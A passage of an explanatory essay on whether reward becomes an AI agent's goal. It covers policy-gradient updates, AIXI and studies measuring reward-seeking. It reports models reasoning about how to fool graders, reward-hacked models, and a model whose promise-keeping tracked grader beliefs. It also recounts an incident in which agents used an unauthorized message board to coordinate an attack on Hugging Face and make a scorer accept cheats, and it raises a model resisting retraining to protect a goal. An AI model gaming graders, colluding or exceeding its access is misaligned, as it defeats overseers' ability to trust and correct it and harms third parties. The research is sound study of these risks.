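$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the action, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose a robot goes left or right with equal probability, and a single weight, now at 0, controls the choice. It goes right and earns a reward of 1. With $\alpha$ at 1, the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

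The reward here only determines how much the weight changes. The robot does not have to observe, predict or represent the reward. If it never tampers with the reward during training, no update makes tampering more likely. AIXI, by contrast, chooses actions by predicting their rewards, so it can prefer a way of getting reward that it has never tried.

A trained agent can learn a goal that matches neither the reward nor what its designers intended. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

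In a note added in 2023, Turner says that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. It therefore doesn't cover agents that plan with a model of their reward. Some critics say that it no longer describes language models either, because a language model can recognize that it is in training and reason about what the grader, the person or program that scores its output, will accept. If this reasoning leads to higher scores, the update above will strengthen it. Turner's argument establishes that reward need not become the goal, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in a particular model.

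There is now a good deal of evidence that models think about their graders. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader, sometimes while mentioning that they were told not to. It also cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contain an explicit rationale, which often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But a model's written reasoning may not match the cause of its actions, so a test that doesn't rely on that reasoning is better.

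In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, devised a way to measure reward-seeking. They define it as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one case, someone asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

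To test this more carefully, they trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. The documents for the first copy implied that graders reward a feature $f$ of computer code, while the company's leadership wants the opposite. The documents for the second copy reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

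where $G$ stands for the grader's preference and $D$ for the other authority's. If the first copy uses the feature 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a gap of −60. The design needs two authorities because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and adopt the feature to please them.

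Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The late version's choice to keep or break this promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's choice did.

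As a check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less deeply.

This is the closest experimental parallel to AIXI so far. A designer changes what AIXI pursues by changing what it learns about rewards, and the researchers here changed a model's behavior by changing its beliefs about the grader. The late o3 checkpoints behaved as if they had a fairly stable tendency to satisfy the grader, guided by a belief that the researchers could replace. This is some evidence that the tendency and the belief are separable in the loose sense that applies to AIXI. It doesn't show that they are two distinct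 parts of the model, because training on the documents changed the same weights that produce the tendency.

The same training made the model both more capable and more reward-seeking, and a different kind of training might have separated the two changes. The results are therefore not evidence against the view that goals are independent of intelligence. They do suggest that current methods may push capable models towards one particular aim, but the orthogonality thesis is not a claim about how likely that is.

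A more dramatic example of effort directed at grading occurred in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI used an unauthorized message board during a cybersecurity test to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six-day examination of the agents' conduct at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats.

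An agent that valued a high score above everything else might well act like this, as AIXI would, but so might an agent that wanted the score for some further purpose. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both kinds, because a model could seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal from modification. If developers offered to retrain the model so that it would win approval more easily, only a model that was protecting another goal should have a reason to object. The coding tests cannot distinguish the two, because both would write in whatever style they thought the grader rewarded.
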